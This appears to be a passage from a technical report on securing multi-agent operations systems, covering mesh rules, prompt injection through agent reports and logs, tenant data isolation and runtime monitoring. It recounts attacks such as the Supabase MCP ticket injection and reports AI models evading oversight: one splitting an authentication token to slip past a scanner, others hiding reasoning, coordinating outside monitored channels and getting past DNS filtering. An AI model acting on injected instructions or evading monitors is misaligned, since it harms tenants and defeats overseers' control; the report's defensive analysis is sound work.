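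Adding a waypoint can create a gap. The waypoint connects to the destination under its own identity, so the remediation agent's ztunnel can no longer identify the diagnosis agent as the caller, and the existing rule blocks legitimate traffic. An engineer who fixes this by allowing the waypoint, but doesn't move the original rule to it, may let every caller through. The company needs the original rule at the waypoint and another rule at the destination that accepts traffic only from the waypoint.

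Request rules can also fail when the proxy and the application interpret a path differently. Suppose a rule forbids `/data/secret` and an attacker requests `/data//secret`. The proxy allows the request because the path doesn't match the rule, but the application treats the double slash as a single one and returns the secret. Istio recommends listing the permitted paths instead of the forbidden ones, so that the proxy refuses any path that doesn't match.

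### A malicious instruction over a valid connection

Suppose tenant B's hostile company name misleads the diagnosis agent, whose report then tells the remediation agent to delete the database index.

The report passes every check in the mesh. The diagnosis agent's certificate is valid, its proxy holds the matching key, and the rules permit it to send reports to the remediation agent. The request uses the usual HTTP method and path. Encryption protects the malicious instruction in the report from being altered or read in transit.

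The mesh has correctly identified the sender, so stronger encryption or shorter certificate lifetimes wouldn't prevent the deletion. The policy engine has to block it. The mesh still limits who can attempt the attack directly, because the text has to pass through an agent whose reports the remediation agent accepts. Without the mesh, an intruder in any service could send the same instruction.

### How meshes fail in operation

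Istio accepts both mTLS and unencrypted traffic by default. This permissive mode lets a company add services to the mesh gradually, but it is easy to leave on. In this mode, a service rejects unencrypted traffic only if it has a rule that names a caller's identity, because unencrypted traffic carries no identity. Jimmy Song notes in *Securing Istio* that teams can also turn permissive mode back on for their own services, and therefore advises platform teams to restrict who may edit the setting. At the invoicing company, that restriction has to cover the remediation agent, which might otherwise stop requiring mTLS to repair a failing connection.

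During an outage, operators may also be tempted to allow a whole namespace, because that fixes a blocked connection at once. If a mesh-wide rule denies all traffic by default, a forgotten permission causes an error instead of leaving an unnoticed opening. In ambient mode, waypoints need their own default-deny rule.

Some traffic never goes through the mesh's proxies. Istio's sidecar proxies capture only TCP traffic, and they skip certain ports. An application may also be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic to the sidecar, because the two share a pod. Istio therefore guarantees only that a client can't bypass another pod's sidecar. If the triage agent bypasses its own sidecar, the remediation agent's sidecar still checks connections from it. But the triage agent may be able to reach a destination that has no sidecar, such as a site on the internet.

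The most serious failure is a compromise of istiod, the component that manages Istio's proxies and, by default, issues their certificates. An attacker who controls it can create a certificate for any identity, reprogram every proxy and, typically, read secrets stored in Kubernetes. According to Istio's documentation, this is as serious as losing control of the whole cluster. The mesh's encryption, identity checks and connection rules would all fail together, so they are not three independent layers of defence.

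If SPIRE or another outside authority issued the certificates, istiod would not hold the signing key, but an attacker who controlled istiod could still reprogram the proxies. The company should not give agents permissions that reach istiod or the certificate authority. The same risk is a good reason to run the second-level monitor in a separate cluster.

### Controlling what leaves

A rule that protects the database from the triage agent doesn't stop the diagnosis agent from sending a password to an attacker's website. Istio has a setting that blocks traffic to destinations the company hasn't registered, but its documentation describes this as best-effort because a compromised pod may bypass the proxy that applies it.

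*Hardening Kubernetes Security with Istio Ambient Mode on Flat Networks*, a practitioner's account on Istio's website, combines a mesh with rules that the operating system's kernel enforces:

1. An engineer registers each permitted outside address.
2. When a service looks up a registered address, ztunnel returns a placeholder and routes the connection through an egress gateway, a proxy that handles all outgoing traffic.
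3. Kernel-level rules block every other route out of the service's pod, so evading the mesh doesn't help.
4. Only the egress gateway may connect to the internet.

These rules identify the gateway by a label on its pod. Anyone who can create a pod with that label can give it the gateway's unrestricted access, so the label is another setting the remediation agent shouldn't be able to edit. Song adds that a team may register an outside service in a way that skips the gateway.

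*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes stricter limits for agents on Kubernetes. An agent may reach only the DNS service, a gateway to its tools, and its language model. It can't contact Kubernetes directly. The rules use hostnames because cloud services often change their IP addresses.

At the invoicing company, such a list would include the suppliers' status pages but not the attacker's site, so it would block the attack in which the diagnosis agent adds a password to the address of an attacker's web page.

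Data can still get out with the list in place. The agent sends data in its context to the model provider by design, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges. A hostname rule that allows this traffic also allows traffic to an attacker's account with the same provider, because both accounts use the same address. Both sample configurations permit DNS lookups of any name, though the company could limit them to names it has approved. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that one of its agents had got past DNS filtering, so name filtering shouldn't be a company's only barrier.

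Podala Narasimha finds that Microsoft and Google have built-in support for hostname rules, while Amazon's Kubernetes service needs extra software or a proxy. Microsoft warns that performance may degrade above about 1,000 requests per second for each pod, a rate that a team of five operations agents is unlikely to approach.

### One network identity for each running agent

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) argues that a cluster's service mesh is too coarse for agents. Its platform starts a new copy of an agent for each conversation and gives each copy its own certificate on a separate encrypted network, OpenZiti. Policies determine which services the copy may reach. When the copy has been idle for five minutes, the platform stops it and deletes its network identity.

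Their criticism fits Kagenti's namespace rules better than it fits Istio in general, since Istio can already tell the diagnosis agent from the remediation agent. Agyn improves on Istio when many copies of one agent run at once. Suppose the invoicing company starts a diagnosis agent for every incident. Under Istio, these agents would normally share a service account, so blocking a compromised copy by identity would also block the others. With Agyn, an engineer could cut off one copy and leave the others working. A policy could also limit the copy that handles tenant A's incident to tenant A's services.

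Agyn also keeps tools in separate containers and gives each secret only to the container that needs it, so the agent can't access a database password even if the network rules fail.

There is little evidence yet on how well the platform works. Benkovich and Valkov compare it with four rivals on a list of features, and only their product has them all. They report no attack tests or overhead measurements, and they say that finer control over who may connect to each exposed service is unfinished. For a company with four long-running agents, giving each agent its own service account and Istio rule would provide most of the benefit.

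### Gateways that inspect tool calls

Envoy routes requests mainly by their headers. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes it as unable to read prompts or interpret tool calls, which are in the request body, and points to lighter proxies built for agents as an alternative. Such a proxy can read the name and arguments of each tool call and send them to a policy engine.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) calls a layer of these proxies an agent mesh. The mesh can allow each message or tool call, block it, remove part of its content, or ask a person to review it. Fixed rules can reliably check permissions and spending limits, but detecting a malicious instruction usually takes another model, whose judgement the paper treats as probabilistic. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested a prototype in 150 runs, using a script in place of the human reviewer to approve every request.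 The runs show that the prototype can pause an action, but not that a person would catch a bad one.

Podala Narasimha describes an attack in which an agent reads a log line containing an instruction to free capacity by scaling a checkout service to zero. The gateway's rules block any request for zero copies. If an engineer has misconfigured the gateway, a separate rule in Kubernetes blocks the change. Enforcing the limit in two separate programs is sound, and the mesh's own layers lack that independence.

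Both rules forbid only a cut to zero copies, so a request to cut a busy service to one copy breaks neither. The only remaining safeguard would be the human approval that the design requires in production. The sample Kubernetes rule covers only accounts in the agents' namespace, but in this design the tool servers make the changes. A company that copies the rule has to extend it to the tool servers' accounts. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of overhead or attack success and leaves those experiments to later work.

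A gateway can inspect only the traffic that goes through it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists an agent's reasoning, its reading of memory, and its actions inside a code sandbox among the things a gateway can't control. One central gateway makes auditing simpler, but if it failed, every agent would lose access to its tools. Putting a small gateway beside each agent reduces that dependence but adds software to maintain.

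Established meshes are adding similar features. InfoQ's *Buoyant Announces MCP Support for Linkerd* (2025) reports that Buoyant had extended Linkerd, a rival to Istio, to manage MCP traffic. In March 2026, CNCF's *Istio Brings Future Ready Service Mesh to the AI Era* (2026) announced experimental support in Istio for agentgateway, a proxy designed for agents and MCP. Istio's *Use agentgateway* explains how to run it as a waypoint, but the feature is off by default. Istio configures agentgateway only through a standard set of Kubernetes routing resources, which doesn't include Istio's own authorisation rules. The company should therefore check that its existing rules would still apply before replacing an Envoy waypoint with agentgateway.

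### Messages that stay signed across several hops

mTLS protects a message between two neighbouring programs. If the diagnosis agent's report goes through a gateway, the gateway decrypts it and sends it on over a new connection. The remediation agent then has proof that the gateway sent the message, but not that the diagnosis agent wrote it. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about the original caller's identity, which disappears at the first program that ends the encrypted connection. A compromised waypoint could use this position to change "restart" to "delete".

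Budzyn and colleagues propose that the agent that writes a message sign the message itself. The diagnosis agent would sign its report with its private key, the gateway would forward the report with the signature attached, and the remediation agent would verify the signature on arrival. If the report is in JSON, a common text format, a program that reads and rewrites it can change its spacing or order and so invalidate the signature. They therefore recommend CBOR, a binary format that can represent the same content as the same bytes every time.

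A gateway that removes suspicious text from a signed report invalidates the author's signature. The gateway could sign the edited version and attach the original, but the remediation agent would then receive the removed text. It would be simpler for the gateway to reject the report and request a new one from the diagnosis agent.

Messages also grow if every agent adds a signature. A common signature today takes 64 bytes, so five add 320 bytes. ML-DSA, a replacement designed to withstand quantum computers, takes between 2,420 and 4,627 bytes, so five would add roughly 12 to 23 kilobytes. The added size is minor for a repair report but matters more for agents on drones or sensors.

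Budzyn and colleagues go further and suggest attaching a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a message satisfies a stated policy without revealing its content. They concede that such proofs are slow to generate and that a hallucinated or malicious result still passes if it fits the policy. The invoicing company can read its own agents' messages, so it has little need to hide their content from the checker. Ordinary signatures would protect the repair reports from a compromised gateway, but the diagnosis agent would also sign the order to delete the index.

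## How is one customer's data kept away from another customer's agent?

The mesh lets the diagnosis agent reach the database tool, but that tool's database holds both tenants' invoices. An investigation for tenant A must return only tenant A's records. The same rule applies everywhere else the agents store or copy data, and using agents creates several more such places.

### Three ways to divide a database

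A company can give each tenant its own database, with its own address and password. It can also keep one database and give each tenant a separate schema (a named group of tables) or encryption key. Or all tenants can share the same tables, with a database rule that filters rows by tenant.

| Design | What a single mistake exposes | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate database | A leaked password or a wrong address exposes one tenant | Highest, because engineers back up, upgrade and watch every database |
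| Separate schema | A wrong schema name exposes one tenant, and a login that can open every schema exposes all of them | Moderate, because engineers repeat each table change in every schema |
| Separate key | A leaked key exposes one tenant to anyone who also has the encrypted data, and a service that can use every key exposes all of them | Moderate, because engineers manage many keys and encrypted fields are hard to search |
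| Shared tables with a row rule | A missing rule exposes every tenant's rows in that table | Lowest |

Costs rise quickly if the company gives each customer separate agents and language models as well as separate data stores. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that such a system grows with the number of customers, whether or not they use it. With 200 customers and two models, it needs 400 model endpoints, while a system with shared models needs two. Arceo and Narsing therefore share the models and control which data enters each prompt.

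Separate databases can still leak. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) tested a design in which each tenant had its own vector database and credentials, and 2 of 35 attacks on those credentials succeeded. That rate is a poor guide to the risk at other companies, since it depends on how well each company protects its credentials. The design's main benefit is that stolen credentials open only one tenant's database, but the company loses that benefit if the diagnosis agent holds the credentials for all of them.

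### A row-level rule for two tenants

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can enforce a row rule itself. Suppose the invoices table contains three rows:

| id | tenant_id | total |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | A | 400 |
| 102 | A | 250 |
| 201 | B | 900 |

An engineer turns on row-level security and writes the rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_tenant ON invoices
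  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant'));
```

The rule compares each row's tenant with a value attached to the database connection. For an investigation of tenant A's incident, the database tool sets that value and then runs the diagnosis agent's query:

```sql
SET app.tenant = 'A';
SELECT id, total FROM invoices;
```

The result contains invoices 101 and 102. If the agent adds `WHERE tenant_id = 'B'`, it gets no rows, because a row has to satisfy both the query and the rule.

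The rule can return the wrong tenant's data when programs reuse connections. Opening a connection is slow, so most services keep a pool of open ones to reuse. Suppose the tool returns the connection above to the pool with `app.tenant` still set to `A`. A report job for tenant B then picks it up, but the job's programmer forgot to set the value. Tenant B's report now contains tenant A's invoices, 101 and 102. The database logs no error because it applied the rule correctly to the wrong value.

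The usual remedy is `SET LOCAL`, which keeps the value only until the current transaction ends. If all the code uses it, a job that fails to set its own value gets an error or an empty report rather than another customer's invoices.

PostgreSQL skips row rules for superusers and for accounts with the `BYPASSRLS` permission. By default, it also skips them for the account that owns the table, which many applications use to log in. If the diagnosis agent logged in with the owner's account, the same query would return all three invoices, whatever the value of `app.tenant`.

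In 2025, a team at General Analysis demonstrated this weakness on Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a developer asking the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reads the database through Supabase's MCP server using the `service_role` role, which bypasses every row rule. One ticket contains a customer's instructions to the agent.

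According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, the customer could only create tickets and messages, and the human support worker couldn't open sensitive tables. The agent, however, could run any SQL on any table. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) reports that the instructions directed the agent to copy private data into a text field that the attacker could read. The attack was staged, and no real customer's data was stolen. Still, the row rules were on and restricted the customer's own login, so an audit of the rules alone would have found nothing wrong.

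### Why the model must not choose the tenant

The rule above has another weakness if the diagnosis agent writes its own SQL. Any login, even a read-only one, can change `app.tenant`, and PostgreSQL's `set_config` function can do so from inside an ordinary `SELECT`. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in a log for the agent to switch to tenant B before running its query.

The company can give each tenant its own database login and write the rule to compare each row with the login's name. A session that logged in as tenant A can't become tenant B without tenant B's credentials. The drawback is that each tenant needs a separate pool of connections.

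The same principle applies to tools that don't accept SQL. If a tool is called as `find_invoices(tenant, status)`, the model supplies the tenant, and malicious text in a log can mislead it into supplying a different one. `find_invoices(status)` prevents this by removing the tenant from the arguments. The authorisation server puts the tenant in the signed access token, and the tool verifies the token, reads the tenant from it and picks the matching login. Tech for Dev, a developer's blog, recommends giving the agent's code a data-access object that is already limited to one tenant, so that no request made through it can reach another tenant's data.

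An automated alert has no user token to identify which customer, or tenant, it concerns. The incident system should look up the tenant in the inventory of services and customers, not take it from the alert's text. Scheduled jobs should also include the tenant. Tech for Dev lists queuing a job with a record's ID but not its tenant as a common mistake.

Some agent frameworks leave this separation to the customer. The *Security & Auth* documentation for Agno, a framework for building and running agents, states that isolation between users is off by default for callers who present a JWT. When authorisation is on, the software still checks each caller's permissions, but a caller allowed to read sessions can read other users' sessions too. With isolation on, the software takes the user's identity from the verified token, though callers with the administrator scope can still see everything.

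Turning the setting on might not separate the invoicing company's tenants, because Agno runs a service account under the account's own name. If the diagnosis agent used one service account for every incident, its records about both tenants would belong to the same "user".

### Vector indexes

A vector index stores each passage of text as a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can find passages with similar meanings but different wording. The diagnosis agent might search such an index for past incidents that resemble tonight's. If tonight's incident concerns tenant A but tenant B had a very similar fault last month, tenant B's report may rank first.

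Arceo and Narsing express the missing condition formally. For a query $q$ from user $u$ over documents $D$, a safe search returns

$$\{d \in D : \text{relevance}(q,d) > \theta \;\land\; P(u,d) = \text{permit}\},$$

where $\theta$ is the relevance threshold and $P$ is the access policy. An ordinary vector search applies only the first half.

The test used three invented tenants, each with 100 documents. In each set-up, 300 queries asked for another tenant's material. Without the access check, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, while none did with the check in place. Another 90 queries contained prompt injections, which retrieved other tenants' data 62–80% of the time without the check and never with it. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the language model took several seconds to answer.

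The near-total leakage shows that relevance ranking provides no isolation. It doesn't mean that most production searches leak, because these queries deliberately sought other tenants' documents in an index with no protection. The zero is not very surprising either, since a correctly written filter should always block a forbidden document. The practical danger is a bug in the filter. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs in application code over 1,000 queries and found a leakage rate of 0.2%, compared with none using PostgreSQL's row-level filtering. Two leaks are too few for a precise estimate, but at 10,000 searches a day the same rate would mean about 20 leaks daily.

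The check should run on a server that the agent can't alter. Arceo and Narsing also found no leakage when the client program called the filtered search, but a compromised client could call the unfiltered one instead. Moving the whole loop of model and tool calls to the server added about three seconds per request.

Some indexes find the closest passages first and then discard those the user isn't allowed to see, which can leave few or no results. In Arceo and Narsing's test, this method found all the relevant passages when the index held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled the list of closest matches. No data leaked, but an engineer whose agent finds nothing may be tempted to loosen the filter. An index that filters during the search avoids the problem.

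### Long-term memory

Many agents save notes from one task to use in the next. As a result, a note the diagnosis agent wrote while handling tenant B's incident can appear in its prompt when it handles an incident for tenant A.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a shared memory gives an agent another user's login. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They stored 763 past logins in one shared memory and gave the agent the five entries that best matched each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, those entries included another user's login. Across 54 versions of the memory and search method, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the memory by user brought it to zero.

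The agents rarely used what they saw. One model acted in another user's account in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in 3 of 60 when the notes read as facts about the current user. In a much harder test, So and colleagues replaced the user's login for one app with someone else's, worded as the user's record. All seven models used the wrong login, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15, with no attacker involved.

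Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. Naming the wrong owner brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from an authenticated source. So and colleagues present naming owners as a second layer behind access control, which seems right, because the wrong agent can still read a login that has its owner's name on it. They also found 29 runs that passed AppWorld's success check while using another user's account. A company that tests only whether its agents finish their tasks could miss the same mistake.

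Filtering by owner also works, provided every search path applies the filter. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with invented users. The leak could be blocked by dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking ownership just before the text reached the model. The memory product AgentMemory failed a test of separation between users in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). Someone later reported that its shared search function did not filter memories by the agent they belonged to.

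### Prompt and response caches

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it answers. Providers cache the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them to answer faster when another prompt begins with the same text. If customers share the cache, one of them can guess how another's prompt begins, send the guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent that text.

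*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of the 8 shared the cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after the disclosure, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

Separation between customers can fail when they reach the provider through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers under its own accounts. In late 2025, Fahey sent random prompts of 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) from one OpenRouter account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another, using 250 pairs in each scenario. Groq's metadata showed a cache-hit rate of 100% between accounts, and OpenAI's showed 4.8%. Fireworks doesn't report cache hits, but its response times differed far more than chance would explain. Fahey found no sharing between accounts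 that connected directly or used their own provider keys through OpenRouter.

Fahey's test proves that the accounts shared a cache, but not that an attacker could read an unknown prompt, because the second account already had most of the text. An attacker would have to guess the unknown prompt piece by piece.

If the invoicing company sends both tenants' prompts to a provider under one account, it is in OpenRouter's position, because the provider treats the tenants as one customer. This matters most if tenants can send their own prompts, for example through a support assistant. The company could use a separate provider account for each tenant, or start every prompt with a secret random string unique to the tenant. With the string, prompts from different tenants would never begin the same way, but the company would lose the savings from caching instructions that all tenants share.

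A response cache stores finished answers, so a mistake exposes their text. If the company saves tenant A's list of overdue invoices under the key `overdue-invoices`, tenant B may receive that list. The key has to include the tenant's identifier.

Some response caches also match questions by meaning, so differently worded questions can get the same stored answer. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that these caches are inherently prone to collisions, because the loose matching that lets them reuse more answers also lets an attacker craft a question that matches someone else's. The paper's attack replaced other users' answers and redirected agents' tool calls. In a shared cache, tenant B could therefore also plant an answer for tenant A's agent to follow. Giving each tenant a separate cache would keep planted answers from reaching other tenants.

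### Traces and monitoring logs

A conversation trace records an agent's prompts, tool calls and results so engineers can see what happened. When the diagnosis agent reads invoices 101 and 102, the trace may copy both into the telemetry store, which has no rule limiting which rows an agent can read. Any agent with permission to read logs can then read those invoices, including one working for tenant B. The monitoring agent reads traces from every tenant all night, so it may see more customer data than any other agent.

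The company can remove prompts and tool results from traces before they reach the shared store, or keep the full text in a separate store for each tenant. A tenant label on each trace helps engineers find the right one, but the company shouldn't use the label to control access, because a program can attach the wrong one. Tech for Dev also notes that a common format for passing such labels between services has no protection against tampering.

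If tenant A cancels its contract, the company has to delete tenant A's invoices and the copies of its data in the vector index, the agents' notes, the cached answers and the traces.

### Answers delivered to the wrong customer

A system can retrieve the right data and still send it to the wrong customer. Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025, as Jessica Lyons reported in The Register. On 4 June it found a bug and took the server offline. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana warned customers that people at other organisations who used the server might have seen some of their information. This could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025).

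No outside attacker caused the exposure, which could have lasted about five weeks at most. Lyons found no details of the coding error in Asana's incident report, so outsiders can't tell which check was missing. The public updates were also slow. In IsDown's copy, *Outage in Asana* (2025), the 5 June entry mentions only maintenance, and the word "bug" first appears on 16 June.

A flaw in MCP's official TypeScript software kit is better documented. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), a public vulnerability record, versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 could send one client's response to another when a program used a single server object and a single transport, the part that handles the connection, for several clients. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-25536* entry treats reusing the server and reusing the transport as two separate faults. A programmer might naturally create one of each and use them for every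 request. The OSV record rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10 but doesn't show that anyone lost data through it.

Row-level security wouldn't have helped here. The database would have returned tenant A's rows to a tool working for tenant A, and the software kit would then have delivered them to tenant B.

Tech for Dev recommends a test that can catch many such errors. Tenant A saves a fact about case 123, tenant B asks for case 123, and the test fails if tenant B gets anything back. The test can catch a fault like the one in the software kit only if both tenants connect through the same server and make their requests at the same time.

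### An operations agent that serves every tenant

All of these controls depend on each task belonging to one tenant. But the diagnosis agent works for both tenants, and a fault in their shared database may affect them at the same time.

The company could run a separate diagnosis agent for each tenant. An attacker who deceives tenant B's agent then gets nothing from tenant A, and each agent can keep a memory of its own tenant's incidents. But 200 tenants would need 200 agents, and running them all continuously would use 144,000 agent-hours in a 30-day month, even if each tenant needed only 20 minutes of diagnosis.

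Short sessions would need about 67 hours for the same work:

1. The incident system identifies the tenant from the inventory.
2. The platform starts a new copy of the agent with an empty context. The authorisation server issues a token that names the tenant and expires after ten minutes.
3. The agent investigates and writes its findings to that tenant's incident record.
4. The platform destroys the copy, along with its files and open connections.

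Separating tenants by session is weaker than separating them permanently in one respect, because if the platform reuses the process to save time, text or code left behind by tenant B's session can affect tenant A's. A new container for each session removes most of that risk and adds a short delay. Arceo and Narsing's software supports shared agents, separate ones and a mixture, but their experiments don't compare the three. For the invoicing company, separation by session is probably the better default, with permanent instances for tenants whose contracts or regulators require them.

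Neither arrangement lets an agent detect that both tenants have the same problem. To make that possible, the company can give a coordinating agent measurements that contain no customer text, such as the number of queries waiting for each table. Each session can also send the coordinator a suspected cause chosen from a fixed list. If sessions sent free text instead, an instruction hidden in tenant B's data could reach the coordinator and, through it, tenant A's session.

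The remediation agent can make most repairs without reading any customer's records, but it can still harm both tenants. If it restarts the export service to help tenant A, tenant B's exports stop too. Only separate services for each tenant would prevent that.

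## How is the behaviour of running agents monitored?

When the remediation agent restarts the export service, the policy engine confirms that the restart is allowed. A typical rule doesn't check whether this is the fifth restart in an hour, or whether all five were triggered by the same odd log line. Monitoring looks for patterns like these by recording what the agents do and examining the record while they run.

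### What to record

Besides an agent's final answer, Luo and Leon-Garcia count tool calls, data accesses, delegations between agents and requests for human approval as behaviour that a company needs to govern. Part of the invoicing company's trace for the 02:00 incident might look like this:

| Time | Agent | Action and arguments | Result | Acting for | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:01 | Triage | Open an incident for tenant A's exports | Incident 311 | engineer-7 | 1 KB |
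| 02:02 | Triage | Ask the diagnosis agent for the cause | Accepted | engineer-7 | 1 KB |
| 02:03 | Diagnosis | Read 30 minutes of export logs | 1,840 lines | engineer-7, through triage | 410 KB |
| 02:04 | Diagnosis | List queries waiting for locks | 12 queries | engineer-7, through triage | 3 KB |
| 02:07 | Diagnosis | Report to remediation: lower the export connection limit | Received | engineer-7, through triage | 2 KB |
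| 02:31 | Remediation | Set the limit to 40 (it was 60) | Applied | engineer-7, through triage and diagnosis | 1 KB |

Each entry should also include the number of the entry that led to it and the model and prompt versions. An engineer can then trace the edit at 02:31 to the log lines the diagnosis agent read at 02:03. Many dashboards make this hard. Nguyen and colleagues describe screens that list each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the whole chain. In one of their scenarios, the label "Schedule follow-up emails" covers five tool calls, including a query to a customer database with 50,000 records. A column for data volume would make that query stand out.

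The tool that carries out an action should record the result, because the agent may be wrong about what it did. In *AZOWL AgentOps Task-Scoped Governance for Deployed Agent Applications*, Hong (2026) gives each task a fixed number that links the sender's authority, the program that ran the task, any approval, and a receipt from the service that carried out the work. Hong distinguishes this receipt from a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows only that a program is still reporting. The invoicing company should likewise close a repair only when the deployment tools confirm it.

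The agent's inputs matter as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, recommend logging the source of each retrieved document and a hash of its text. The hash later shows whether somebody altered the document. They also log where a tool's output appeared in the prompt, since models are more likely to follow instructions near the end.

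A log of official messages can miss conversations that agents hold elsewhere. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised in a package manager, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). A company that runs agents therefore also needs records from shared storage and the network.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can use that text to learn the purpose of a command. But the text may be incomplete. Diario TI reports OpenAI's view that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. OpenAI has also found that a model can learn to hide misconduct if it is penalized in training for reasoning that exposes it, so OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample. A company that uses such models but doesn't train them should not let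 innocent-sounding reasoning cancel an alert about a suspicious tool call.

### Rules, baselines and language-model judges

A fixed rule compares an entry with a condition that an engineer wrote. The company could raise an alert when the diagnosis agent reads more than 500 invoices in a session, or when the remediation agent edits a service outside the incident. Zhang and colleagues suggest rules for the text that agents read, such as flagging invisible characters or a sentence in a field that should contain only "true" or "false". Rules run quickly and use little compute, and an engineer can see why a rule raised an alert.

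Scanners that look for fixed patterns miss whatever their writers didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and joined them when its program ran, so the scanner had no complete token to match.

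A statistical baseline compares an agent's behaviour with its own past. Suppose the diagnosis agent makes an average of $\mu = 20$ queries per incident, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 4$. For an incident with $x$ queries, the monitor computes

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and raises an alert if $z$ is above 3, which here means more than 32 queries. An incident with 45 queries scores 6.25. Nobody had to predict what the agent would do with the extra queries. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to meaning, by measuring how far a request lies from the usual cluster of harmless ones.

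Baselines miss harmful activity when its volume is normal. Deleting a database takes one command, and an attacker who copies a few records each night may never exceed the limit. Baselines also cause false alarms during serious outages, when agents have good reason to do unusual things.

Changes to the agent cause more trouble. Suppose the company installs a new model that works in smaller steps and averages 34 queries per incident. Most incidents now trigger an alert. If an engineer resets the baseline to the new average with the same spread, the limit rises to 46, and the suspicious incident with 45 queries no longer triggers an alert. New prompts and new kinds of task can have the same effect. The company also has only twelve incidents a month from which to estimate the new baseline. If an attacker is active during the first month, the baseline will include the attacker's activity as normal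 behaviour.

Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, argue that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they work towards programmed objectives, but concede that it is still hard to tell legitimate adaptation from compromise. The company can reduce the problem by keeping a separate behavioural baseline for each version of the model and prompt, and by running each new version on recorded incidents before releasing it. The recordings will not contain a response to every query the new version makes, so fixed limits should stay in force while the baseline is new.

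The third option is to have a language model judge a whole sequence of actions. The model receives the engineer's original request, the agent's permissions and the trace, and assesses whether the actions lead towards something the engineer would approve. It has a good chance of recognising the split token, because the program that joins the fragments appears in the same sequence as the blocked attempt.

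The judge is slower and costs more than a rule, and its quality depends on its underlying model. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those using two other models from the same family, partly because OpenAI had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. A judge also can't assess evidence missing from the trace, and an attacker may plant text in a log to mislead it.

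### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Take a company much larger than the invoicing company, whose agents carry out one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alerts and } 999{,}990 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

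Fewer than 1% of the alerts are genuine. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 84 hours a day, a full day's work for about ten people. Catching every harmful action would add only half a genuine alert per day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, to roughly one in 105,000, for half of the alerts to be genuine.

Grouping actions into sessions can help a great deal, depending on how the company does it. Suppose each session contains 100 actions and the ten harmful actions fall in ten different sessions. If the company keeps the old detector and merges its alerts by session, each harmless session still has 100 chances to trigger a false alarm. The probability of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, about 9.5%, which leaves about 950 harmless sessions to review.

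The load falls sharply only if the detector judges each session as a whole. With the same error rates per session, it would raise about ten false alarms a day. Those error rates are assumed, and a detector may well make more mistakes when it reads 100 actions at once than when it checks one.

Staged review checks everything with a detector that uses little compute, then checks the flagged items with one that uses more. For example, a language model might review the 1,000 or so alerts, keeping 95% of the true ones and dismissing 98% of the false ones.

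| Method | Harmful actions found per day | False alarms per day | Genuine share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each action | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Merge those alerts by session | 9.5 | 950 | 1% |
| Judge each session as a whole | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Judge each action, then review the alerts | 9 | 20 | 31% |

An engineer can read 29 alerts a day, but the second stage discards some true alerts, so overall detection drops from 95% to about 90%. It also can't catch harmful actions that the first-stage detector missed.

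### Actions that are harmful only together

Suppose a user in tenant B's sales office is allowed to see only that office's invoices, but can report faults and read the incident notes. One night the user reports 40 failed exports, and in each report asks for 250 "affected" invoices to be listed in the notes.

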